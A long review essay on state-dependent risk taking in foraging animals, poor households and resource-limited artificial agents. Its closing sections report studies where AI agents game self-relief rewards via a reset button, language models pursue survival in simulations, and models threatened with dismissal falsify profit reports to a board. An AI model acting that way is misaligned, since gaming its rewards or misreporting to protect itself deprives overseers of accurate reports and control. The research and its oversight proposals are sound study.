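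Houston and Rosenström mention a general form of this defence, which goes back to McNamara. When an experiment doesn't find the predicted switch, the prediction may have been wrong because the experimenter oversimplified the environment that the animal expects.

Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues, in *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, show how much the environment can matter. Their model forager gains or loses energy at one of four rates, and each rate tends to persist for a while. It starves if its reserves reach zero and breeds whenever they reach an upper limit. They then give it a single chance to replace its usual gain or loss with a gamble that has the same average. For a forager with 50 units of reserves and a gamble on 30 units, the best choices are:

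| Current conditions | Certain option | Gamble | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | Gain 8 | 27% chance of gaining 30 | Certain option |
| Moderately good | Gain 2 | 7% chance of gaining 30 | Gamble |
| Moderately bad | Lose 2 | 7% chance of losing 30 | Certain option |
| Very bad | Lose 8 | 27% chance of losing 30 | Gamble |

The rule that the forager gambles only when it is losing energy fails in the two middle rows. People often show the same pattern, for instance when they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In the model, the pattern occurs because the offer is also a clue to conditions in the near future. As conditions become less persistent, the clue becomes less informative and the pattern disappears.

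Researchers can use the defence after the fact to explain almost anything. Houston and Rosenström describe one study in which researchers argued that chimpanzees should be risk-prone because their food in the wild is uncertain, and another in which researchers argued that lemurs should be risk-averse because Madagascar is unpredictable. Both arguments start from an uncertain environment but reach opposite conclusions, and each conclusion matched how the animals behaved. To make the defence useful, researchers have to specify how the environment changes and derive the best policy before running the experiment. That is hard because nobody has measured most of the quantities in such a model.

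### Risk attitudes as a side effect of memory

Animals might also be sensitive to risk for reasons unrelated to budgets. According to scalar utility theory, an animal remembers an amount with a typical error proportional to its size. To choose, the animal draws one remembered value for each option and picks the option with the better value.

Suppose the typical error in a bird's memory of an amount is 40% of that amount, a figure that researchers have estimated for starlings. The bird chooses between 3 units of food for certain and an even chance of 1 or 5. It picks the variable option about 6% of the time when it recalls the 1, and about 80% of the time when it recalls the 5, because it sometimes remembers the 5 as smaller than the 3. On average it picks the variable option 43% of the time, so it looks slightly risk-averse. If the numbers are seconds of delay, the bird prefers the smaller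 remembered value and picks the variable option 57% of the time, so it looks slightly risk-seeking. Both preferences result from memory error and don't depend on the bird's energy reserves.

This theory explains the pattern in the 1996 review well, but Houston and Rosenström point out that it always predicts risk-aversion when the two options have equal averages and the variable one has two equally likely amounts. The later experiments with pigeons, rats and apes did not match this prediction. The theory also predicts behaviour that is too random. In one experiment, pigeons chose between two variable delays with different averages. The theory implies that they should pick the one with the longer average at least a quarter of the time, but they rarely did.

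### The food that came in hard times

Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2004 that starlings' preference for a food source depends on how hungry they were when they learned about it, not only on how much food it provides. They taught the birds about one source while keeping them at low weight and about another while feeding them well. Given a choice, the birds preferred the source they had learned about while hungry, even when it took longer to deliver food. Other researchers found similar preferences in fish and locusts.

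A bird's past hunger doesn't change what a food source will provide now, so a preference based on that hunger looks like a mistake. It also makes the energy budget rule harder to test. If an experimenter makes birds hungry while they are still learning about the options, a later preference may reflect what they learned rather than their present energy budget.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston proposed in 2012 that a simple and useful rule could produce the starlings' preference. An animal keeps a running value for each option and picks the option with the higher one. After each use, it updates that value:

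new value = (1 − β) × old value + β × perceived reward

Here β is the learning rate. The perceived reward depends on the food received, u, and on the animal's reserves at the time, r, which run from 0 to 10:

perceived reward = u × e^(k(r − 5))

The best setting in the standard case was k = −0.2. Two units of food then feel like 3.6 to an animal with 2 units of reserves and like 1.1 to an animal with 8. The animal therefore overvalues an option it mostly used when it was hungry. This could help it survive, because an option that provides food in hard times is worth remembering.

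Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, tested the rule in the same model. An animal has to survive a winter of 500 steps and uses one unit of energy at each. Conditions are either good or sparse, and have a 2% chance of changing at each step. The animal can't observe them directly. After energy use, a risky action gains an average of 0.8 units in good conditions and loses 0.2 in sparse ones, while a safe action gains an average of 0.4 in good conditions and 0.2 in sparse ones. The animal can choose between the two actions half the time, and otherwise has to take whichever is available.

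They compared the proposed rule with two simpler ones. One always plays safe when it can. The other is a two-state automaton, a device that remembers only whether it is currently in "risky" or "safe" mode. It switches to safe after the risky action yields nothing and back to risky after the risky action yields 2 units, which makes it a form of win–stay, lose–shift. Halpern and Seeman also included an imaginary animal that always knows the true conditions, to show the best that any rule could do. They simulated 100,000 winters for each, and then tried a second world in which the safe action gains only 0.1 units on average and the animal can choose 90% of the time:

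| Rule | Survival with the original settings | Survival in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true conditions | 91% | 86% |
| Always plays safe | Almost 91% | 70% |
| Two-state automaton | Over 85% | 74% |
| Values weighted by hunger | Just under 80% | 5% |

Playing safe works so well with the original settings because the risky action is better only in good conditions, when an animal that plays safe soon fills its reserves anyway. The hunger-weighted rule fails because it adapts slowly. With the original learning rate of 0.02, an option's old value takes about 34 uses to fade by half, so after a long good spell the animal keeps taking the risky action in sparse conditions. In the second world, that loses 0.4 units a step on average, which would empty even full reserves in about 25 steps.

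The criticism is persuasive, because a model in which always playing safe keeps more animals alive can't explain why natural selection would favour a more complicated rule. But the simpler rules don't explain the starlings' preference either, as Halpern and Seeman acknowledge. An animal using their rules must also know from the start which action is safe, while one using the hunger-weighted rule can learn the value of any option. They suggest that an animal could identify the safe action by tracking its last 10 to 15 rewards, or that animals may combine the two approaches. Kacelnik told them that the preference for the hard-times source fades once animals have used both sources in the same condition, which fits a rule for unfamiliar options better than a permanent bias.

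### Reserves as a memory

Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Trust your gut* that an animal's energy reserves rise when food is plentiful and fall when it is scarce, so the reserves already contain a rough record of recent conditions. The animal may therefore not need to keep any running values.

In a model by Higginson and colleagues, an animal decides how intensively to forage over a winter of 2,000 steps. Foraging half as intensively halves its chance of finding food but cuts its risk from predators to a quarter. At full intensity, its chance of finding food in each step is 70% in good spells and 30% in bad ones, and each spell lasts 100 steps on average. They compared a Bayesian learner, which estimates current conditions from its whole history of successes and failures, with an animal that responds only to its reserves. Survival differed by 0.04%, and by less than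 1% in most of the other conditions they tried.

The Bayesian learner had a clear advantage only when food supplies changed drastically and fairly often, roughly every 20 steps. Reserves respond too slowly to keep up with such changes. When food supplies changed far more often than that, learning didn't help much because the animal had too little time to learn the current conditions.

The simple rule of going by reserves also coped better with surprises. If spells became much shorter or longer than those to which the animals had adapted, an animal that always knew the current conditions could do worse than one that followed the rule, because it would be wrong about how long those conditions would last.

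Higginson and colleagues calculated the best response to each level of reserves by working backwards, and they assume that natural selection would arrive at something similar, so their results don't show that a reserves-only rule is easy to find. Once the rule exists, an animal can follow it without calculating anything. To test whether real animals use such a rule, the researchers suggest manipulating hormones that help to regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, separately from how much food an animal finds. An animal that relied on its physical state would respond to the hormones, and one that relied on memory would respond to the food.

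Another shortcut is to maximise information instead of reward. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, simulated foragers that could either gather evidence about which of two patches was better or commit to one and receive a reward or a penalty. The better patch could change after each commitment. Foragers that maximised information had more consistent results than those that maximised reward, but earned less on average, by at most about a quarter to a third of the reward for one correct choice.

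Barendregt and colleagues measure this consistency by dividing the average reward by its standard deviation. The same fraction determines survival in the derivation of the energy budget rule if the animal's requirement is zero. With a higher requirement, consistency can be a disadvantage. Suppose one strategy earns 60 on average with a standard deviation of 40, and another earns 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If the animal needs 20, it survives 84% of the time with the first strategy and 93% with the second. If it needs 70, it survives 40% of the time with the first and 16% with the second. Seeking information is also no simpler to carry out, since both kinds of forager in the study used Bayesian learning and planned ahead by backward induction.

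### Money games and the desperation threshold

With people, experimenters can set the budget and the deadline exactly. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) summarises a series of games in which players receive money only if they finish with a minimum number of points. Players tend to take more risks when they are below the threshold and fewer when they are above it, as the energy budget rule predicts.

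The instructions may partly explain why people fit the rule better than animals do. The experimenter can tell people where the threshold is and what each gamble offers, while a rat has to learn both. People also tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when someone describes the odds to them, and too little when they learn the odds from experience. When people and pigeons learned from experience in the same procedure, their attitudes to risk were similar.

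Real poverty may create thresholds of the same kind. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, call their version the desperation threshold model. It assumes that some basic needs can't be partly met. Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, notes that a tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still be evicted. Just above the threshold, people should be especially cautious, because a small loss could make them lose their home. Below it, they have less to lose and should take risks that might get them back above it. Similarly, a football team losing 1–0 near the end of a knockout match may send its goalkeeper forward to attack, because losing 2–0 is hardly worse.

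The model could reconcile findings that seem to conflict. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, poorer people were less likely to put their savings into risky assets. But in the poorest 1% of US zip codes in states with lotteries, the average adult spends $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%.

*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023) reports that falling below a threshold led people in small experimental societies to steal, which reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. But participants could lose only a small cash bonus, and they were mostly educated and relatively well off. Like the points games, this experiment shows that people respond to a threshold created by an experimenter, but it can't show whether poor people face such a threshold in everyday life.

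### Early hardship or present need

Another explanation of risk taking among poor people is that a harsh childhood has a lasting effect on their behaviour. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that reminders of death push people towards different life strategies depending on how rich or poor they were as children. In a state-dependent model, the risk taking instead results from people's present circumstances.

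A 2020 meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues found that harshness and unpredictability in early life correlated slightly with how much risk people said they took, but not with their choices in hypothetical gambles or laboratory tasks. Houston and Rosenström consider this more consistent with state-dependence. They reason that self-descriptions may reflect people's past circumstances, while the tasks measure how they behave now.

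That interpretation depends on the tasks being good measures of risk-taking. De Courson and colleagues note that hypothetical gambles predict real behaviour, such as smoking or migration, less well than asking people how willing they are to take risks. The tasks may therefore have missed an effect of childhood that the questionnaires picked up. A better test would follow the same people as their resources changed.

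### The threshold outside the laboratory

de Courson and colleagues' 2025 study did follow people over time. It used monthly surveys of 232 French and 240 British adults over a year. Each month, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure amount, which ranged from €100 to €700.

In a simplified version of the model, only meeting basic needs counts. Someone €100 short should always take the sure amount, since even the smallest covers the gap. Someone €600 short should take the gamble over every sure amount up to €500, because none of them is enough. Someone who considers only the average payoff should gamble against €100, €200 and €300, and be indifferent at €400. The model therefore predicts that as people get poorer, they should take fewer gambles at first and then more, so a graph of risk taking against resources should be V-shaped.

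The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective one asked people how likely they thought they were to become destitute or to lose their home or job. In the next table, risk takers are those who chose at least five gambles and risk avoiders are those who chose none:

| Group of answers | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
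|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income and costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by people's own estimates | 12% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among the poorest, although the rise in risk takers on the objective measure could be due to chance. The model predicts this mixture if the threshold varies from person to person, because a poor group will include some people just above their own threshold and others below it.

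The evidence for the V itself is weaker. The V appeared clearly only with the subjective measure, and only when the researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. Smooth curves did not fit significantly better than a single line. Only about 190 of the nearly 4,900 answers (3.9%) lay below the turning point, and some of these came from the same people in different months. Anxiety could also make people both take more risks and rate their finances as worse than they are.

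Attitudes to risk could also affect how much money people have, since reckless people may lose their money and very cautious people may miss chances to earn more. But participants' attitudes to risk were only moderately stable from month to month, so a fixed personality is an incomplete explanation. De Courson and colleagues also cite a study of older Americans by Akesaka and colleagues, in which those who depended heavily on social security were willing to take more risks just before their payments arrived. That study is closer to the junco experiments because it compares people at times when their budgets differ.

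Desperate risk taking may be rare. In *Living on the Edge*, a study of people's experiences of poverty, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026) found that most people just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or antisocial behaviour, such as cheating or stealing, emerged only in a few cases of severe hardship in which people had no outside support. If help from family or the state keeps most people above the threshold, a survey of the general population will include very few people the model predicts will gamble.

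## How to build artificial agents whose choices depend on their resources

The designer of an artificial agent can choose what it maximises, whereas a biologist has to work out what an animal is maximising. The agent may still behave in ways that nobody wanted. The designer can make its choices depend on its resources in three main ways: stopping the agent when its budget runs out, rewarding it for keeping its needs close to a target, or changing the priority of its goals as its state changes.

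### A budget that ends the run

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that adds every gain to its budget and subtracts every loss. If the budget reaches zero, the run stops and the agent can earn nothing more. The agent aims for the highest average total over a fixed number of rounds, so its stated goal is neutral towards risk.

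With n rounds left and a budget of b, the value of an action has two terms:

average of (R or −b, whichever is larger) + the sum, over all next budgets b′ above zero, of P(b′) × Vₙ₋₁(b′)

Here R is the reward from this round. The first term encourages recklessness because it caps the agent's losses at what it has left. An agent with 10 units that causes a loss of 100 loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the rule that protects shareholders from a company's debts. The second term encourages caution because it represents the agent's future, which the agent loses if the run ends.

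Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction so far. If it reaches zero, the user leaves. A satisfied reaction adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant can give a vague answer, a moderate one or an extremely detailed one. With one round left, they have these values:

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Value to the agent with a budget of 10 | With 50 | With 100 |
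|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Always +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Extreme | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

The moderate answer has the best average, but an agent with a budget of 10 prefers the extreme answer because the agent counts only a tenth of the worst loss. An agent chooses the moderate answer only if its budget is above 50.

A longer conversation gives a poor agent more to lose. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and 300 rounds left, each worth about 7 points. The extreme answer has a 5% chance of ending the conversation, an expected loss of about 105 points. Eleven vague answers would raise the budget to 21, enough to survive one dissatisfied reaction, and would give up about 6 points each, or 66 in total. The agent should therefore start with vague answers. With 50 rounds left, the expected loss from the 5% risk is only about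 18 points, so the agent should give the extreme answer. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues solved the example by backward induction for increasing numbers of rounds, the agent stopped choosing the extreme answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

They prove general versions of these results:

- A rich agent maximises its average reward and ignores the risk of running out. A budget that could absorb the worst loss in every remaining round is always enough for this, so the agent needs less as the end approaches.
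- A poor agent with a long future protects its survival, even if safe actions earn much less.
- A poor agent near the end can be reckless, choosing the action with the best upside and ignoring how bad the downside is.

The last result resembles the energy budget rule, but the assistant has no threshold to reach. It gambles because its losses stop at zero, even when gambling has a lower true average.

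### When someone else pays for the loss

If a trading agent bankrupts a company, the agent's run ends and it incurs no further losses, but the person it works for may still have debts to pay.

Making the penalty larger may have no effect. Suppose the designer raises the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000. The true average payoff of the extreme answer falls from 4.5 to −40.5, but an agent with a budget of 10 still values that answer at 9, because it can't lose more than 10.

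Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding outcomes that the harmful action can't produce. In the example, only the vague answer leads to a neutral reaction, so a bonus of more than 8 for neutral reactions makes the agent give that answer. The designer would prefer the moderate answer, but that is harder to encourage. A bonus for satisfied users would raise the value of the extreme answer slightly more, because it satisfies users 95% of the time instead of 90%. If satisfaction keeps its value of 10, the agent chooses the moderate answer only if it earns a reward when users are dissatisfied, which is absurd.

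They also suggest making the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more future to protect. They estimate that fewer extra rounds are needed when the safe action improves the chance of survival by more. But a long horizon can also make a poor agent give vague answers worth 1 point when the user would prefer a moderate one.

It is simpler to count the full loss against the agent even when the run ends. The extreme answer is then worth 4.5 to the agent in the last round, the same as to the user. This only works if the designer can measure the whole loss, including any part that appears after the agent has stopped.

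To see whether real AI systems behave this way, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models $1 each and a choice of two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The game stops if the player runs out of money. If losses stop at zero, a player with three rounds left should start with the golden coin, which leads to $6.88 on average, against $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds left, the player should start with the silver coin, which leads to $11 on average, against $10 for golden.

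OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason this way, chose silver in both games. When the experimenters told the three reasoning models to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not as statistical evidence. Their instructions also didn't say whether a player who has $1 and loses $10 still owes the other $9. Gemini 2.5 Pro cancelled the debt when it calculated for three rounds but counted the full loss when it calculated for ten. Silver is the better start in the ten-round game either way, but in the three-round game it is better only if the debt counts. The models' recklessness therefore depended on how they interpreted the rules as well as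 how well they could plan.

### Rewards for returning to a target level

Bodies keep variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine this idea with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They define the agent's drive as its distance from a target level, and its reward as the amount by which an action reduces that drive:

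reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the target is 10 and the drive is the squared distance from it. Two units of food then have these rewards:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is valuable to a hungry agent, worthless to one that is nearly full, and harmful to one that is full. If an agent has several needs, its drive combines how far each one is from its target.

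Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its total deviation from the target, provided it discounts the future. Discounting makes the agent correct deviations early. Without it, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. Suppose one agent goes from 8 to 10 and stays there for two more steps, while another falls from 8 to 4, stays at 4 for a step and then returns to 10. Without discounting, both earn 4. If each step's delay reduces a reward by 10%, the first agent still earns 4, but the second earns −32 + 0.81 × 36, or about −2.8.

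The theory can also explain why animals sometimes act before they are in need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a warning signal each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming itself in advance reduced its later deviation from its target temperature.

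But a target level can't replace a final payoff in every situation. Suppose an agent at level 4 has one visit left before dusk and needs to reach at least level 8 to survive. It can take 2 units of food for certain, or a 50% chance of 4 units and otherwise nothing. If it takes the certain food, it earns a reward of 20 but starves. If it gambles, its average reward is only 16, but it has a 50% chance of surviving. The agent will choose the certain food unless death carries a separate penalty. Any drive that makes each unit of food more rewarding to a hungrier agent has this problem, because the reward curve is concave below the target, which makes the agent avoid risk.

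### Whether goals with a target are safer

Many people worry that a powerful AI system with a simple goal will pursue it without limit, at the expense of everything else. A target gives an agent a reason to stop, because too much is as bad as too little. If the agent has several targets and the penalties are squared, it also has a reason to attend to its most neglected need. Reducing a shortfall from 6 to 5 lowers the penalty by 11, while reducing one from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3. An agent whose needs are nearly met also has less to lose if someone interrupts it or changes its targets.

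In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) favours goals of this kind and provides eight simulated environments for testing whether agents can pursue them. The tests show whether an agent maximises something it should keep at a target, sacrifices one goal to another, neglects safety limits or uses up shared resources. For goals with no natural target, such as making money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that each extra unit counts for less.

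The main objection is that an agent with a modest target can still go to extremes to make sure of hitting it. Suppose a warehouse agent must keep exactly 100 boxes in stock, with a squared penalty for any difference. If it thinks the stock is equally likely to be 99 or 101, its expected penalty is 1. It can reduce this by counting again, locking the doors or keeping people out. However certain it becomes, more certainty still improves its score.

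Defenders of homeostatic goals reply that the agent will also have other targets, and that the time and resources it spends guarding the boxes will at some point serve those targets better. But a capable agent might avoid this trade-off by creating a second agent that only guards boxes. The defenders answer that any damage the second agent does should still count against the first agent's other targets. This works only if those targets cover everything the second agent might damage, and listing all of that is as hard for a homeostatic agent as for any other.

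Language models don't reliably respect targets either. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested them on simple tasks of this kind and found systematic failures that resemble runaway maximisation. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta call it strange that a problem usually discussed for reinforcement learning also appears in language models.

### An agent that satisfies itself without doing the task

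Homeostatic rewards add up to at most the drive at the start, so an agent can't earn an unlimited amount by cheating, but cheating may still be worthwhile. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using a small grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned a reward for finishing and further rewards for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75.

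Metoyer then gave some agents a button that set all three needs to zero. Across four settings, agents trained with a standard learning algorithm solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

The rewards favoured finishing the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. In each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal. The best policy uses the button and finishes the task, but the agents didn't learn it.

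They also did not learn to press the button all the time. Their choices stayed close to random, and in one setting they pressed it on only 6% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent acting at random. They often picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of attempts. A likely reason is that the button removed the rewards that would have guided them, since opening a door relieves nothing when an agent's needs are already at zero.

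Charging for the button solved the problem. In the setting where Metoyer varied the price, each version had 20 runs:

| Rewards and actions available | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for finishing only | 11 |
| Needs added, no button | 20 |
| Needs and a free button | 1 |
| Button costs 0.01 per press | 3 |
| Button costs 0.1 per press | 20 |
| Button costs 1 per press | 20 |

So rewards for relieving needs helped the agent when it couldn't relieve them directly, but left it worse off than having no such rewards when it could. Metoyer could fix this easily, having built the button and knowing which action to penalize. A designer who doesn't know how an agent might reset its own needs can't set a penalty in advance.

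Even without a button, some agents whose needs grew fast enough kept trying to drop and pick up the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. At a growth rate of one thirtieth per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up in this habit, though none did at the slowest rates. The habit earned them far less than finishing the task would have, and it didn't persist in the second task.

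### Priorities that change with the state

An agent can also keep several goals and change the weight it gives each one. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action. Designers can instead write a rule that sets the weights, such as "look for energy when the battery is low".

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-written rules with a learned one. The agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid that contains a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy and uses one with every action. Each battery refills the agent's energy, and each fruit earns achievement points. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

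First, a controller learned how to act under any weighting of achievement against energy. A second network then learned which weighting to choose in each state, with survival time as its only goal. Liu and colleagues call these learned weightings "emotional preferences", but they don't claim that the agent feels anything. They compared the learned rule with four alternatives over 200,000 games each:

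| How the agent sets its priorities | Average steps survived | Average fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly energy at 3 units or fewer, otherwise mostly achievement | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Equal weights throughout (the best fixed weights) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Only energy while any battery remains, then only achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned rule | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| No priorities, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

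The energy threshold did worse than fixed weights, even though only the threshold responds to the agent's state. This is probably because energy is only part of the state that matters. The battery box can be four moves away, and an agent that starts looking for it with three units left won't get there.

The battery rule did almost as well as the learned one and behaved similarly. In 93% of the states where the learned rule gave all its weight to achievement, no batteries were left. But the learned rule also used intermediate weights and depended on other parts of the state, which gained it another 0.44 steps on average.

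The agent trained directly to survive lasted longest. The same ranking held in a larger version with a danger zone, where that agent survived 16.26 steps and the agent with learned priorities survived 14.81. The learned rule can only choose among behaviours the controller already knows, and Liu and colleagues prove that how far it can fall short depends on how closely those behaviours can match the best policy.

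Liu and colleagues point out that the learned rule collected far more fruit than the survival agent. However, the goal used to train the rule gave fruit no value. The rule collected fruit because the controller's behaviours had been built around fruit and energy. If the designer wants fruit as well as survival, it is better to include both in the final payoff and let the agent work out the trade-off for each state. Otherwise, a better-trained rule might collect less fruit.

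### Language models short of energy, chips or cash

Language models usually aren't designed with a budget or drive, but users can put them in situations where resources matter. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed several models in a simulated world where they needed energy, without telling them to survive. All of them tried to survive and rarely ignored sources of energy. Some put themselves first, while others gave up resources for the group or concentrated on reproducing.

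The paper suggests that the models learned this from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They may also have identified the kind of simulation they were in and behaved as people would expect in it. Either way, a designer can't assume that a language model has no goal of survival just because the instructions don't mention one.

A model that tries to survive may still respond badly to scarcity. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play poker, normally with 1,000 chips per player. In one experiment, they cut a single player's chips to 500 or 100 and left the others unchanged, with ten runs of 100 hands per condition. They recorded how often the model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared.

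Most models became more cautious as their chips ran low. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro cut back most on entering hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. In a separate experiment, Rong and colleagues increased the compulsory bets for everyone, and the models responded similarly.

This shows that most of the models' choices depended on their resources, but not whether the models adjusted well. They were told to choose a legal action and were given no threshold to reach, no deadline and no reward for staying in the game. Without a final payoff, nobody can say how much caution was right. Rong and colleagues make a similar point about Gemini, whose steady play could mean that it was well adapted to both situations or that it failed to detect the difference.

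*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) sets a harder test, in which language models run an online business for a simulated year. They have to spend money weeks before they get it back, because customers' payments stay in escrow for nine days and then wait again for a withdrawal. A run ends in bankruptcy if the bank account is overdrawn on ten mornings in a row. Ten of the 90 runs ended this way, including two by GPT-5.5 that failed on day 17, before any revenue had arrived.

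Seventeen runs had an overdrawn bank account, for a total of 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent could have covered the shortfall by moving money from the business's wallet to the bank. The agents also had no tool that reported how many mornings in a row they had been overdrawn, although this number determines how urgent the problem is. A designer could easily make this state variable visible.

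The benchmark also showed that a large cash reserve made survival more likely but limited growth. The assistant faced the same trade-off with its vague answers. How much cash the business should hold depends on how its owner weighs growth against the risk of bankruptcy, and the agent can't infer that preference from the bank balance.

Threatening a model with termination can also make it dishonest. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), language models acted as a company's financial manager, calculating the year's profit from the accounts and reporting it to the board. Their instructions said that the company would dismiss them after consecutive losses, and the experimenters made sure they knew that their work might go unchecked.

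All four models reported accurately for 2020 and 2021. For 2022, Gemini and Qwen3 gave false figures 40% of the time and DeepSeek did so 60% of the time, while GLM remained accurate. For 2023, Gemini, Qwen3 and GLM were accurate 60% of the time, and DeepSeek 20% of the time. All these figures are multiples of 20%, so each may come from as few as five runs, and the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

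The financial manager could change the number its survival depended on, which a foraging animal cannot do. Metoyer's agents could do something similar with the button that reset their needs. When a designer makes an agent's survival depend on a measurement, someone other than the agent should therefore take that measurement. For the financial manager, the board could calculate the profit from the accounts.
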